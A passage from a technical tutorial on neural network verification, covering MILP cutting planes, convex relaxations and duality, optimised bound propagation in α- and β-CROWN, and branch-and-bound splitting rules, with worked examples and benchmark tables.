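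A neuron with 784 inputs has 2^784 such constraints, far too many to write down. The verifier starts with the usual encoding, solves the relaxed problem, and looks for the constraint that the solution violates most. Each input contributes one of two terms to the upper bound, depending on whether it belongs to the subset. Choosing the smaller term for every input gives the tightest constraint at that solution. This takes time proportional to the number of inputs. For example, take the relaxed solution (1, 0), with d1 = 0.75 and a1 = 1.5. The first input contributes either x1 + 1 − d1 = 1.25 or d1 = 0.75, and the second contributes either x2 + 1 − d1 = 0.25 or d1 = 0.75. The smaller terms add up to 1, which is less than 1.5, so the verifier adds the corresponding constraint, a1 ≤ x2 + 1. Constraints added this way are called cutting planes, or cuts.

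An older encoding is equally tight and needs no cuts, but it gives every neuron its own copy of all its inputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this adds about a million variables.

Anderson and colleagues compared the encodings on two digit-classification networks with 692 ReLUs each, using a radius of 0.1 and 100 test cases, each pairing an image with a wrong label. Gurobi ran on a single thread with a 30-minute limit. One network was trained normally, and the other was trained with a penalty on large weights, which raised the share of stable neurons from 28 to 73 per cent.

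| Encoding | Ordinary training | Penalty on large weights |
|---|---|---|
| Usual constraints with the new cuts | 174 s | 9 s |
| Usual constraints with Gurobi's own cuts | 1,233 s | 435 s |
| Usual constraints without cuts | 1,800 s (all timed out) | 1,646 s |
| Copied inputs | 890 s | 1,120 s |

The new cuts made Gurobi about 7 times faster on the first network and 47 times faster on the second. Each run continued until Gurobi proved the exact optimum or reached the time limit. With the usual constraints and Gurobi's own cuts, 79 of the 100 runs on the first network and 30 on the second reached the limit, so the true speedups are probably larger. The speedup may be different when only a verdict is needed, because the solver can stop once it has determined the optimum's sign. Even with the cuts, one query on an ordinarily trained network of 692 ReLUs took about three minutes.

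### MILP in current verifiers

Few leading tools now pass an entire large network to a MILP solver. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that the top tools at recent competitions combine several methods, and that linear bound propagation has been particularly successful. According to *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), a full MILP with hundreds of unstable neurons generally yields inaccurate bounds, even with Gurobi. It argues for a partial MILP, which keeps binary variables for selected ReLUs and relaxes the others. The resulting bound is still valid, because relaxing a ReLU only adds possible behaviour.

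MILP remains useful for small networks and for parts of larger problems. Ladner and colleagues describe three tools at VNN-COMP 2026 that use it. α,β-CROWN, the winner, solves MILPs for smaller networks and takes the constants l and u from its own optimised bound propagation. Vibecheck, which came second, includes MILP solving alongside zonotopes, star sets and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Bright, which came seventh, can pass individual cases from its search to a MILP solver.

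Exact encodings also have uses outside verification. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2023) surveys linear and integer programming methods for training networks and reducing their size. When a trained network predicts the result of a decision, optimising a different objective under the same constraints can find the decision with the best predicted result.

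## Convex relaxations, duality and optimised bounds

A MILP solver starts from a linear program whose minimum is already a valid lower bound on the margin, so many verifiers stop there. Solving the linear program is still slow for a large network. Lagrangian duality gives a lower bound on the minimum without a solver, and linear bound propagation is one way to compute this bound.

### The triangle relaxation

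For an unstable ReLU with pre-activation between l and u, the triangle relaxation replaces a = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

The pairs (z, a) that satisfy them form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Eliminating the binary variable from the relaxed MILP constraints gives the same triangle.

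Ehlers used this relaxation in Planet in 2017, as one step in a search over activation patterns. Wong and Kolter (2017) used it on its own in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their linear program for a whole network contains the limits on the inputs, an equation for every weighted sum, a = z for each always-active neuron, a = 0 for each always-inactive neuron, and the triangle constraints for each unstable neuron.

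For the small network, this program gives the bounds we have already seen, m ≥ −0.5 and g ≥ 0. The gain over intervals can be much larger in deep networks. Wong and Kolter generated a random network with two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons. On one small box, its first output ranged from 1.81 to 1.85. The triangle relaxation gave bounds close to this range, while the interval bounds ran from −11.68 to 13.47. On larger boxes, more neurons became unstable and the relaxation became much looser.

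### Bounds from multipliers

Suppose every run of the network satisfies a constraint p ≤ 0. If we multiply p by a nonnegative number, called a multiplier, and add the result to the margin, we get the Lagrangian, which is at most the margin on every run. Its smallest value over all runs is therefore a lower bound on the smallest margin. We still get a lower bound if we minimise over a larger set that is easier to handle, for instance by dropping the constraint. This property is called weak duality. For a constraint p = 0, the multiplier can also be negative, because the added term is zero on every run.

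Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, applied this to the network's exact equations. In the small network we can attach multipliers μ1 and μ2 to the equations for z1 and z2, which gives the Lagrangian

2.5 − ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2) + μ1(z1 − x1 − x2) + μ2(z2 − x1 + x2).

We minimise it over z1 and z2 in [−2, 2] and the inputs in the square. No constraint connects these variables any longer, so we can minimise over each one separately. For a neuron, μz − ReLU(z) is linear on each side of 0, so we only need to compare its values at −2, 0 and 2.

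| μ1 = μ2 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.25 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 | −3.5 |

All four bounds are valid. Setting both multipliers to zero gives the interval bound, and a better choice gives the bound from the linear program. The best bound found so far is always sound, so a verifier can start with any multipliers, improve them by gradient steps and stop when it runs out of time.

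No choice of multipliers gives a better bound than −0.5 here. Dvijotham and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, the best multipliers give exactly the answer of Ehlers's linear program, even though they started from the exact network. This is because, once the multipliers are fixed, each neuron's part of the problem is to minimise a linear function over the graph of the ReLU. A linear function has the same minimum on the graph as on the triangle around it, so replacing the graph with the triangle doesn't change the bound.

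In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions by replacing the triangle with the smallest convex set containing each function's graph. They also proved strong duality under mild conditions, so the best multipliers for a relaxed problem give its exact minimum. The remaining gap, between −0.5 and the true minimum of 0.5, comes from relaxing each neuron separately. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) reduces this gap with tighter constraints on individual neurons.

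### Linear bounds as a dual solution

Wong and Kolter derived a dual from the triangles themselves. Only the triangle limits an output *a*, so the total coefficient of *a* in the Lagrangian must be zero. Otherwise, the Lagrangian would decrease without limit as *a* went to either +∞ or −∞. This requirement nearly determines the multipliers.

In m, both outputs have a coefficient of −1. Giving each upper line a multiplier of 1 cancels them:

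2.5 − a1 − a2 + (a1 − z1/2 − 1) + (a2 − z2/2 − 1) = 0.5 − x1.

This is the expression that linear bound propagation produced, with the same minimum of −0.5.

In g, both outputs have a coefficient of 1, so the two lower constraints must cancel them. We can divide the multiplier for each neuron, giving s to a ≥ z and 1 − s to a ≥ 0:

g + s1(z1 − a1) − (1 − s1)a1 + s2(z2 − a2) − (1 − s2)a2 = s1·z1 + s2·z2 − x1.

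Replacing each output with a lower line sz gives the same result. The slope s is therefore a multiplier, and it must lie between 0 and 1 because neither s nor 1 − s can be negative. In this case, propagating a set through the network is the same calculation as bounding an optimisation problem by its dual.

Wong and Kolter noticed that, in a deeper network, this calculation is almost identical to backpropagation. One such backward pass gives a valid bound on the linear program without solving it. Their method is the ConvDual of earlier sections, with s set to the zonotope slope u/(u − l). Salman and colleagues showed that Fast-Lin and CROWN also fit this scheme and differ only in how they choose s.

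The backward pass, like interval bounds but unlike a solver, is differentiable, so it can be used in training. Wong and Kolter used it to train the digit classifier whose robustness Tjeng and colleagues later measured exactly, and obtained the earlier bound of 5.82 per cent on its error. For an ordinarily trained network of the same design, the bound certified none of the images, although PGD found no adversarial example for about 18 per cent of them. Training with the bound took about five hours on one graphics card, between 100 and 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

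Salman and colleagues measured how much precision the single pass loses. They solved linear programs for every neuron and for the final margin. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. On an ordinarily trained digit network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at a radius of 0.02, Wong and Kolter's bound could not rule out an error on 35.11 per cent of test images. The linear programs reduced this to 26.41 per cent, which is a real improvement, but few users have enough computing power for this method.

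### Choosing the slopes by gradient steps

CROWN chooses each slope from the range of that neuron alone, before it knows how the neurons combine. The quantity g shows what this can cost. Substituting z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 into the lower bound gives

g ≥ (s1 + s2 − 1)·x1 + (s1 − s2)·x2,

and the smallest value of the right-hand side on the square is

−|s1 + s2 − 1| − |s1 − s2|.

This formula explains the earlier results: −1 whenever each slope is 0 or 1, and 0 when both are 0.5.

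α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, finds such slopes by gradient steps. Suppose both slopes start at 1, which is CROWN's choice here. The lower bound is then the function x1, which is smallest at x1 = −1. We can take (−1, 0) as the worst input, where both pre-activations are −1. The derivative of s1·z1 + s2·z2 − x1 with respect to each slope is the neuron's pre-activation, so it is −1 for both, and lowering the slopes raises the bound. In geometric terms, the lower line sz passes well below the ReLU's output of 0 at this input, and a smaller slope brings it closer.

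With a step size of 0.25, the first step lowers the slopes to 0.75 and raises the bound to −0.5. A second step lowers the slopes to 0.5 and raises the bound to 0, the exact minimum. A longer step could overshoot, but the resulting bound would still be sound. For example, slopes of 0.4 give a valid bound of −0.2. The verifier keeps the best bound found so far. If a step moves a slope outside [0, 1], the algorithm resets it to the nearest endpoint.

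For fixed values of l and u at every neuron, the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program. In a deep network, gradient steps may fail to find these slopes, because the slopes multiply one another and the search can stop at a local optimum. The dual of Dvijotham and colleagues avoids this problem because it is convex in its multipliers, but it has more variables to optimise.

### Ranges that improve along with the bound

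Xu and colleagues found that optimised slopes can also give tighter bounds than a linear program. In the linear program, l and u must be fixed in advance for every hidden neuron. The upper line divides by u − l, so treating them as variables would make the constraints nonlinear. In α-CROWN, l and u come from the same kind of bound propagation as the final result, so they depend on the slopes in earlier layers and a gradient step can tighten them too.

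We can see this by adding a third neuron to the small network, with pre-activation g and output a3 = ReLU(g). Let the new margin be 0.5 + g − a3. Since g is never negative, a3 always equals g and the margin is 0.5 for every input. With initial slopes of 1 for the first two neurons, a verifier computes only that g lies between −1 and 2, so it treats the third neuron as unstable. The table shows the effect of changing the slopes. The last column gives the result of a linear program that uses the current range for g.

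| Slopes of first two neurons | Lower bound on g | Margin by bound propagation | Margin by linear program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The linear program initially gives a tighter bound than bound propagation. If a verifier builds the program only once, from the initial range, its bound stays at −0.17, and bound propagation improves on that after one step. After the second step, the third neuron is stable and the bound is exact.

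Xu and colleagues observed the same pattern on a trained network over 200 gradient steps. The optimised bound started well below the linear program's bound and soon passed it. A new linear program built from the improved ranges was only slightly tighter. However, if the ranges also come from linear programs, as in the large experiment of Salman and colleagues, no choice of slopes can beat the linear program's bound, because each of those ranges is already the best that any slopes could give.

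### Why graphics processors help

Propagating bounds and computing their gradients with respect to the slopes both consist mainly of matrix products, so a graphics processor can bound hundreds of cases in one batch. The simplex method, by contrast, performs a sequence of pivots, each of which depends on the previous one. Xu and colleagues report that their bounding procedure is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program.

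They tested it inside branch and bound on three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep. Each property stated that small changes to a photograph never lead to one particular wrong label, and each run had a one-hour time limit. The comparison below uses BaBSR, an earlier verifier that solves a linear program for each case. Both verifiers use the same basic rule for choosing which neuron to split.

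| Properties | BaBSR, time | α-CROWN, time | BaBSR, cases | α-CROWN, cases | BaBSR, timed out | α-CROWN, timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 523 s | 12 s | 585 | 2,589 | 0% | 0% |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s | 42 s | 1,471 | 9,233 | 0% | 0% |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s | 634 s | 1,843 | 96,755 | 35.2% | 13.0% |
| Wide | 3,326 s | 375 s | 455 | 53,481 | 50.3% | 8.5% |
| Deep | 2,855 s | 82 s | 365 | 1,439 | 54.0% | 1.6% |

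On the easy properties, α-CROWN examined more than four times as many cases in about a fortieth of the time, so it spent roughly 1/200 as long on each case. It may need more cases partly because this version cannot make full use of the constraints that splitting adds. A later version, β-CROWN, introduced further multipliers for these constraints.

Optimised slopes explain only part of the speed. A rival method from the same year also ran on a graphics processor and avoided linear programs, using a different dual. It took 628 seconds on the hard properties, about the same as α-CROWN, although it needed 230 seconds on Deep. Removing the linear-programming solver probably gave the largest single gain. Optimised slopes remain in use, however. According to Ladner and colleagues, the winner of VNN-COMP 2026 optimises intermediate and final bounds together by gradient ascent.

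### Sigmoid, tanh and products

Any activation function can replace the ReLU if we can find one line below its graph and one above it on the input interval. For positive z, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the line joining the two ends of its graph lies below the curve and every tangent lies above it. For negative z, the sigmoid bends upwards, so the joining line lies above the curve and every tangent lies below it.

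If the range includes both signs, the line joining the ends can cross the sigmoid. Between −2 and 2 it does, so it is neither a lower nor an upper bound. A valid upper line starts at the left end and touches the curve at about z = 0.92. At z = 2 it reaches 0.94, while the sigmoid is 0.88. Tangents at points further to the right are also valid, so the point of contact is a free parameter that gradient steps can adjust, like the slope of a ReLU's lower line. The same construction works for tanh, which has the same shape.

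The method of Dvijotham and colleagues does not need these lines. For a sigmoid neuron, it minimises an expression such as μz − σ(z), where σ is the sigmoid. The minimum lies either at an end of the range or where the derivative is zero, which requires σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) = μ. This equation is quadratic in σ(z), so the verifier compares at most four points. On digit classifiers with smooth activation functions, their bounds nearly matched the best attacks for changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, but the gap widened for larger changes.

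Attention, the operation at the centre of a transformer, multiplies numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose x is at least lx and y is at least ly. Then (x − lx)(y − ly) cannot be negative, and expanding it gives a linear lower bound on the product:

xy ≥ ly·x + lx·y − lx·ly.

The upper limits ux and uy give a second linear lower bound, xy ≥ uy·x + ux·y − ux·uy. Any weighted average of the two bounds is also valid, so the weight is one more parameter to optimise. For example, let x and y lie between 1 and 3 and consider xy − x. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 − 3 = −2. The first linear bound is xy ≥ x + y − 1, so xy − x ≥ y − 1 ≥ 0. This lower bound of 0 is the true minimum.

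Attention also contains exponentials and a division by their sum. The exponential is convex, as is 1/t for positive t, so tangents bound both functions from below and the line joining the endpoints of the interval bounds them from above. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and Zhang, 2020) describes auto_LiRPA, a library that represents a network as a graph of operations and combines the bounds for each operation automatically, so they need not be derived by hand for every architecture. The library can also bound the effect of changing the weights.

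Relaxing one operation at a time loses precision when several operations share the same variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this for networks that control physical systems, where the next state depends on the current one through nonlinear equations of several variables. The method starts from a grid of points with a value at each, chosen so that interpolating between the points never rises above the function. For any choice of slopes, it then places a plane as high as possible without passing above any of the grid values. The plane stays below the interpolation, and therefore below the function, so gradient steps can optimise the slopes without invalidating the bound. Where the function curves too much for a single plane, the algorithm divides the region and fits a new plane to each part.

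## Branch and bound

When a relaxation gives a lower bound of zero or less on the margin, it doesn't settle whether the property holds. For the small network's margin m = 2.5 − a1 − a2, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5, although the true minimum is 0.5. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, bounds the margin in each, and further divides any case whose bound is still zero or less. Land and Doig published the method in 1960 for integer programming, and most complete verifiers now use it.

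### The algorithm

A case is the input set together with a list of extra constraints, such as z1 ≥ 0. The queue holds every case that might still contain a counterexample. It starts with one case, the whole problem.

```
queue ← { the whole problem }
while the queue is not empty:
    take a case C from the queue
    L ← a lower bound on the margin over C
    if L > 0:
        discard C and go to the next case
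    try some inputs in C
    if one of them has margin ≤ 0:
        return "violated" and that input
    if C fixes the state of every ReLU:
        solve the linear program for C exactly
        if it has a solution with margin ≤ 0:
            return "violated" and that input
        discard C and go to the next case
    choose a ReLU that C does not fix, with pre-activation z
    add "C and z ≥ 0" and "C and z ≤ 0" to the queue
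return "holds"
```

The pseudocode leaves four choices open: which case to take next, how to compute the lower bound, which inputs to try, and where to split. Any method from the earlier sections can compute the bound. The inputs to try can be random points, points found by an attack such as PGD, or the input that minimizes the relaxation. BaBSR, which we return to below, tries the minimizing input, as *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes. On the altered network, with 1.5 in place of 2.5, the linear program gives a bound of −1.5 and can return the input (1, 0). The network's true margin there is −0.5, so this input is a counterexample and the search ends before the first split.

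The same loop can also find the exact minimum margin. In Bunel and colleagues' general version, the algorithm stores the smallest margin found so far, discards every case whose lower bound is above it, and stops when the lowest remaining bound nearly equals it. If the stored value starts at 0, the algorithm verifies the property instead of finding the minimum.

### Two trees for one property

The cases form a tree, with the whole problem at the root. The table shows two trees for m, one that splits on neurons and one that halves the range of x1. Both use the triangle relaxation for the bounds.

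| Position in the tree | Splitting neurons | Bound | Splitting x1 | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | whole square | −0.5 | whole square | −0.5 |
| First child of the root | z1 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | x1 ≤ 0 | 1.167 |
| Second child of the root | z1 ≥ 0 | −0.5 | x1 ≥ 0 | −0.167 |
| First child of that case | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | 0.5 | 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Second child of that case | z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 | 0.1 |

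If z1 ≤ 0, then a1 = 0 and only the second neuron needs a relaxation. The upper line of that relaxation gives m ≥ 2.5 − (z2/2 + 1), which is at least 0.5 because z2 is at most 2. Branch and bound saves work through cases like this, where one bound settles two of the four activation patterns.

If z1 ≥ 0, then a1 = z1, and the same upper line gives

m ≥ 2.5 − z1 − (z2/2 + 1) = 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2.

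At (1, 1) this equals −0.5. The split has removed the first neuron's error. But z2 is 0 at this input, and the second neuron's upper line still allows an output of 1. Splitting on z2 makes the network linear in both new cases, and both bounds are exact. The finished tree has five nodes, three of them leaves.

The second tree has the same size, but both neurons remain unstable in every case. The bounds improve because the pre-activation ranges shrink, which makes the triangles smaller. With x1 between 0.5 and 1, z1 and z2 both lie between −0.5 and 2, each upper line is 0.8(z + 0.5), and m ≥ 1.7 − 1.6·x1 ≥ 0.1.

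Halving an input range tightens the bounds in every layer. A neuron split may leave the bounds unchanged in earlier layers and even for other neurons in the same layer. For example, after the split z1 ≥ 0, the range of z2 is still −2 to 2. But halving each pixel's range once for a 28 by 28 digit would produce 2^784 boxes. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) therefore considers only neuron splits, calling input splitting inefficient for high-dimensional inputs. Input splitting remains attractive for the aircraft networks, which have five inputs.

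### When the search must end

The algorithm is sound because every input has z ≥ 0 or z ≤ 0, so the two new cases together cover the old one. The verifier discards a case only after proving that it contains no counterexample. Any counterexample therefore stays in some queued case until the verifier finds it, and an empty queue means that none exists.

The loop ends because each split fixes one more of the network's N ReLUs. The binary tree of cases is at most N splits deep, so it has at most 2^(N+1) − 1 nodes, and the loop handles each node once. When a case fixes every ReLU, the linear program either finds the exact smallest margin, as in the earlier enumeration of patterns, or shows that no input fits the case. The verifier can then discard the case or return a counterexample without splitting again. Splitting on neurons with this final check is therefore complete, at least in exact arithmetic.

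The bound 2^(N+1) − 1 is usually far too high because, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, neurons that become stable in a case do not need to be split there.

The exact check is still needed when the bound is loose, because a loose bound can stay negative even after every ReLU is fixed. The pseudocode in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns "violated" as soon as a case with every ReLU fixed has a negative bound, which is correct only if the bound is exact in such cases.

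Input splitting has a weaker guarantee, because its bounds become exact only in the limit as the boxes shrink. In the small network, interval arithmetic on a square of side w gives a range for m at most 4w wide, so the lower bound is at most 4w below the true minimum. Since m is at least 0.5 everywhere, every square with a side below 0.125 yields a positive bound. With a different constant, the same argument works for any ReLU network whose smallest margin is positive, provided the verifier keeps halving the longest side so that the boxes shrink in every direction.

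If the smallest margin is negative, the margin is also negative at all inputs close enough to the minimiser. Once the search reaches a box that contains only such inputs, any trial input in it is a counterexample. Taking the box with the lowest bound first ensures that the search reaches one, whereas a depth-first search can keep dividing boxes around some other input where the margin is zero.

Neither argument works when the smallest margin is exactly zero. No sound bound can be positive on a box that contains the minimiser, and the minimiser may be the only counterexample. For example, g = a1 + a2 − x1 is 0 at the origin and positive elsewhere. If both inputs range from −1 to 2, repeated halving cuts each range at points −1 + 3k/2^n, for whole numbers k and n, and none of these is 0. A verifier that tests only corners and midpoints therefore never tests the origin, and it keeps splitting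 the boxes that contain the origin forever. Neuron splitting avoids this problem because the linear program for each of the four patterns returns the origin.

Conventions about zero are easy to get wrong. In *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) write the property with "≥" but search for an output of zero or less, so an output of exactly zero both satisfies the property and counts as a counterexample. The 2020 version uses ">". On 27 small test problems, Bunel and colleagues also found that properties took much longer to prove or disprove when they held or failed only narrowly.

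### Older methods as special cases

The 2017 paper's main claim was that verifiers from different research communities were already running this algorithm. The 2020 version adds ReluVal and Neurify to the comparison.

| Method | What it splits | How it bounds a case |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | ReLUs that it has repaired too often | Simplex with a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u |
| Planet | ReLUs, without ranking them | Linear program with triangles |
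| ReluVal | Input ranges, ranked by gradients | Linear functions of the input, propagated forwards |
| Neurify | ReLUs, ranked by gradients | Linear program |
| MILP solver | Binary variables | Linear program with the binary variables relaxed |

A satisfiability solver adds m ≤ 0 to the relaxed constraints instead of computing a lower bound. If the constraints then have no solution, the margin is positive throughout the case, just as a positive lower bound would show. Reluplex searches for a counterexample through its repairs. Planet has no such search and returns a counterexample only after assigning a state to every ReLU. In a MILP, setting the binary variable d to 0 or 1 is the same as adding z ≤ 0 or z ≥ 0.

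Exact reachability with star sets also fits the scheme, but it never discards a case early because it computes the margin only at the leaves. Reluplex's relaxation is looser than the triangle relaxation and gives a bound of −1.5 at the root, but it still closes the case z1 ≤ 0, and the search tree has the same five nodes.

Because the parts are interchangeable, Bunel and colleagues could replace them one at a time and measure what each contributed on 188 properties of the aircraft networks. Their best combination, BaBSB, estimates the effect of halving each input's range, then halves the most promising one. It settled 98.40 per cent of the properties with a limit of one hour per property, while Reluplex settled 79.26 per cent with a limit of two hours.

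- Choosing the input by estimated effect, instead of always halving the longest side, cut the number of cases by about a factor of ten.
- Splitting neurons instead of inputs, with no ranking of the neurons, made little difference.
- Recomputing every neuron's range after each split made a large difference. Planet computes the ranges once, and a version that used the same splits and triangles but refreshed the ranges clearly outperformed it.

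Refreshing the ranges meant that each case took about 2 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, so the gain came entirely from needing fewer cases. The comparison with the older tools is not quite fair, because they used a different and possibly slower linear-programming solver.

### Adding the split constraints to bound propagation

A linear program handles a split by adding the constraint z1 ≥ 0. Linear bound propagation keeps no list of constraints and instead minimises a linear function of the input over the whole box, including inputs that the split has excluded. Akinwande and colleagues point out that neuron splits may therefore fail to tighten these bounds.

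This does no harm to the tree for m, where every bound in the table comes out the same without the split constraints. For g it is fatal. In the case z1 ≥ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, the first neuron passes on z1 and the second outputs 0, so

g = z1 − x1 = x2.

The case covers only the top triangle of the square, where x2 is never negative, but the smallest value of x2 over the whole square is −1. The other three patterns also give −1. If the property were g + 0.1 > 0, which is true, bound propagation would give −0.9 in all four leaves, and there would be nothing left to split.

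β-CROWN repairs this with a multiplier for each split constraint, as in the Lagrangian duals of the last section. In this case −z1 ≤ 0 and z2 ≤ 0, so for any nonnegative β1 and β2

g ≥ x2 − β1·z1 + β2·z2 = (1 − β1 − β2)·x2 + (β2 − β1)·x1.

The smallest value of the right-hand side over the square is

−|1 − β1 − β2| − |β2 − β1|.

The bound is −1 when both multipliers are 0 and rises to 0, the exact minimum, when both are 0.5. The verifier finds the multipliers by gradient steps, the same way it finds the slopes. The derivative with respect to each multiplier is the amount by which the current worst input violates the corresponding split constraint.

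This is the formula we found for the slopes at the root, with 1 − β1 in place of s1 and β2 in place of s2. A split neuron with a multiplier can therefore reproduce every lower line that the unsplit neuron could use, so splitting does not loosen the bound if the verifier optimises the multipliers well. The verifier optimises them together with the slopes of the neurons that are still relaxed. Once every ReLU is fixed, if some input satisfies the split constraints, the best multipliers give the exact minimum of the linear program by strong duality. Gradient steps only approach this minimum, so the termination proof still needs an exact check at the leaves.

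### Choosing where to split

When a property holds, the splitting rule determines the size of the tree. A poor split near the root wastes the most computation, because the verifier repeats the unnecessary work in every case below it.

BaBSB can miss the better split because it compares only the worse half of each. It computes a quick bound for both halves of each input range and picks the input whose worse half has the highest bound. In the small network, halving x1 gives bounds of 1.167 and −0.167, while halving x2 gives −0.167 for both halves. The worse halves are equal, so the two inputs tie, although only halving x1 closes a case. Bunel and colleagues mention comparing the better halves as an alternative, which would select x1.

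Trying every split in this way is too slow for a network with thousands of unstable neurons. BaBSR, the neuron-splitting method from the same paper, estimates all of the effects in a single backward pass. Let c be the coefficient that a neuron's output has when the pass reaches it, b the constant in its pre-activation, and λ = u/(u − l). The neuron's score is

| min(−λcb, (1 − λ)cb) − λl·max(−c, 0) |.

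The first part of the score estimates how the contribution of the constant b changes, taking the less favourable of the two cases. The second part is the height of the upper line at z = 0, multiplied by the absolute value of the coefficient if the coefficient is negative. The split removes this error. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains the same step using the dual problem, where a split removes the relaxed constraints, so their term in the objective becomes zero.

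For m, both neurons have c = −1, b = 0, λ = 0.5 and l = −2, so both score 1, and by symmetry either choice leads to five nodes. If one neuron's range were −0.1 to 2, its score would be about 0.095, because its upper line would hardly rise above the ReLU. For g, both coefficients are positive and both scores are 0, so the scores don't help choose between them. Bunel and colleagues recommend using another rule, such as choosing at random, when all scores are close to zero.

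Bunel and colleagues tested BaBSR on two convolutional digit classifiers, with 4,804 and 1,226 ReLUs. Planet, Reluplex, Neurify and the version that refreshes every range solved none of the easier properties within the 100-second limit. BaBSR beat a MILP solver that used the same neuron ranges on both networks, except on the hardest properties of the smaller one, where the MILP solver was slightly ahead. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the scores become unreliable after many splits. The scores also did badly on artificial networks whose neurons were strongly correlated. In such a network, fixing one neuron nearly fixes several others, but the score is calculated as if everything else stayed the same.

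Filtered smart branching (FSB) combines the two approaches. It shortlists neurons by their BaBSR scores, then computes tighter bounds for both cases of each shortlisted neuron. FSB is the standard rule in α,β-CROWN. Branching rules can also be learned. *Learning to Split* trains one by reinforcement learning, and others have used graph neural networks. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* that the graph-network rules need separate training and tend to suit only problems like those they were trained on.

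Their own rule looks further ahead than FSB. For each neuron on a shortlist of 10 or 15, it simulates a split, splits both resulting cases once more, and scores the outcome. In Marabou, a split that stabilises p neurons in one case and q in the other scores pq/(p + q + 1). Stabilising five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while stabilising nine in one and one in the other scores 0.8, so balanced splits score higher. Because the simulation is slow, the verifier uses it only for the first five levels of the tree and then returns to its usual rule.

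| Verifier and usual rule | Properties | Number | Solved, usual rule | Solved, lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, BaBSR | Regions defined by activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, BaBSR | Networks used in computer systems | 120 | 80 | 80 |
| Marabou, BaBSR | Digits, four networks | 2,000 | 1,082 | 1,101 |
| α,β-CROWN, FSB | Images, six networks | 1,072 | 617 | 619 |

The paper's headline figure of 57 per cent more solved instances comes from the first row, which is an outlier. The result also depends on the settings. Marabou solved 36 instances instead of 47 at four of the five other depths that Davis and colleagues tried. In α,β-CROWN, the gain was mostly in speed. On true properties that required branch and bound, the average time fell by 7 to 22 per cent, depending on the network.

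Simulated splits can also establish facts about the parent case. If a neuron is active in both cases of a split, it is active in the parent case. Suppose we add a third neuron to the small network, with pre-activation g. Linear programming shows that g ≥ 0 both when z1 ≥ 0 and when z1 ≤ 0, so the third neuron is active on the whole square. On the computer-systems networks, lookahead was faster than BaBSR only when it kept these facts. Marabou took 127 seconds on average with BaBSR, 115 with lookahead, and 148 with lookahead when Davis and colleagues discarded the facts.

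α,β-CROWN leaves this part out on the grounds that bounds can become looser after a split. That seems overcautious. A bound that holds in both subproblems also holds for the parent, however the verifier obtained it, and the verifier could keep the parent's bound whenever that is tighter.

### The order of the search

A verifier that stores its cases in a stack searches depth-first, while one that uses a priority queue can take the highest-priority case first. The pseudocode of Elsaleh and colleagues allows either. BaBSR takes the case with the lowest bound first, while Reluplex and Planet use no particular priority to choose cases.

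If the property holds, the order in which the verifier explores cases hardly matters. It has to close every leaf, and it builds the same tree in any order as long as its bounds and splits depend only on the current case. Learned clauses are an exception, since a contradiction found early can close cases elsewhere in the tree. The order matters much more when the property is false, because the search can stop at the first counterexample. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) studies this order. The order also affects memory use, since a depth-first search of a network with N ReLUs never stores more than N + 1 cases, whereas a best-first search may accumulate millions.

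A search can also skip cases. The bound usually rises with each split along a path from the root until it becomes positive, and an ordinary search computes it at every step. Ren and colleagues instead fix several ReLUs at once. If the first positive bound is 12 splits down, for example, their search can test depths 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 10 and 11, computing 8 bounds instead of 12. It has to find the shallowest case that closes because that case covers the most.

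The shortcut relies on bounds rarely falling after a split. In α,β-CROWN they can fall, because each new case starts a fresh search for good slopes, which may do worse than the last. Ren and colleagues recorded the trees for five networks and found that the bound fell after only 0.1 to 3.4 per cent of splits. On 500 properties, the shortcut reduced the average time by 17 to 30 per cent.

### Many cases at once

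α-CROWN is fast on graphics processors because a verifier can take several hundred open cases from the queue and bound them together. The cases are independent and share the network's weights, differing only in their neuron ranges, slopes and multipliers.

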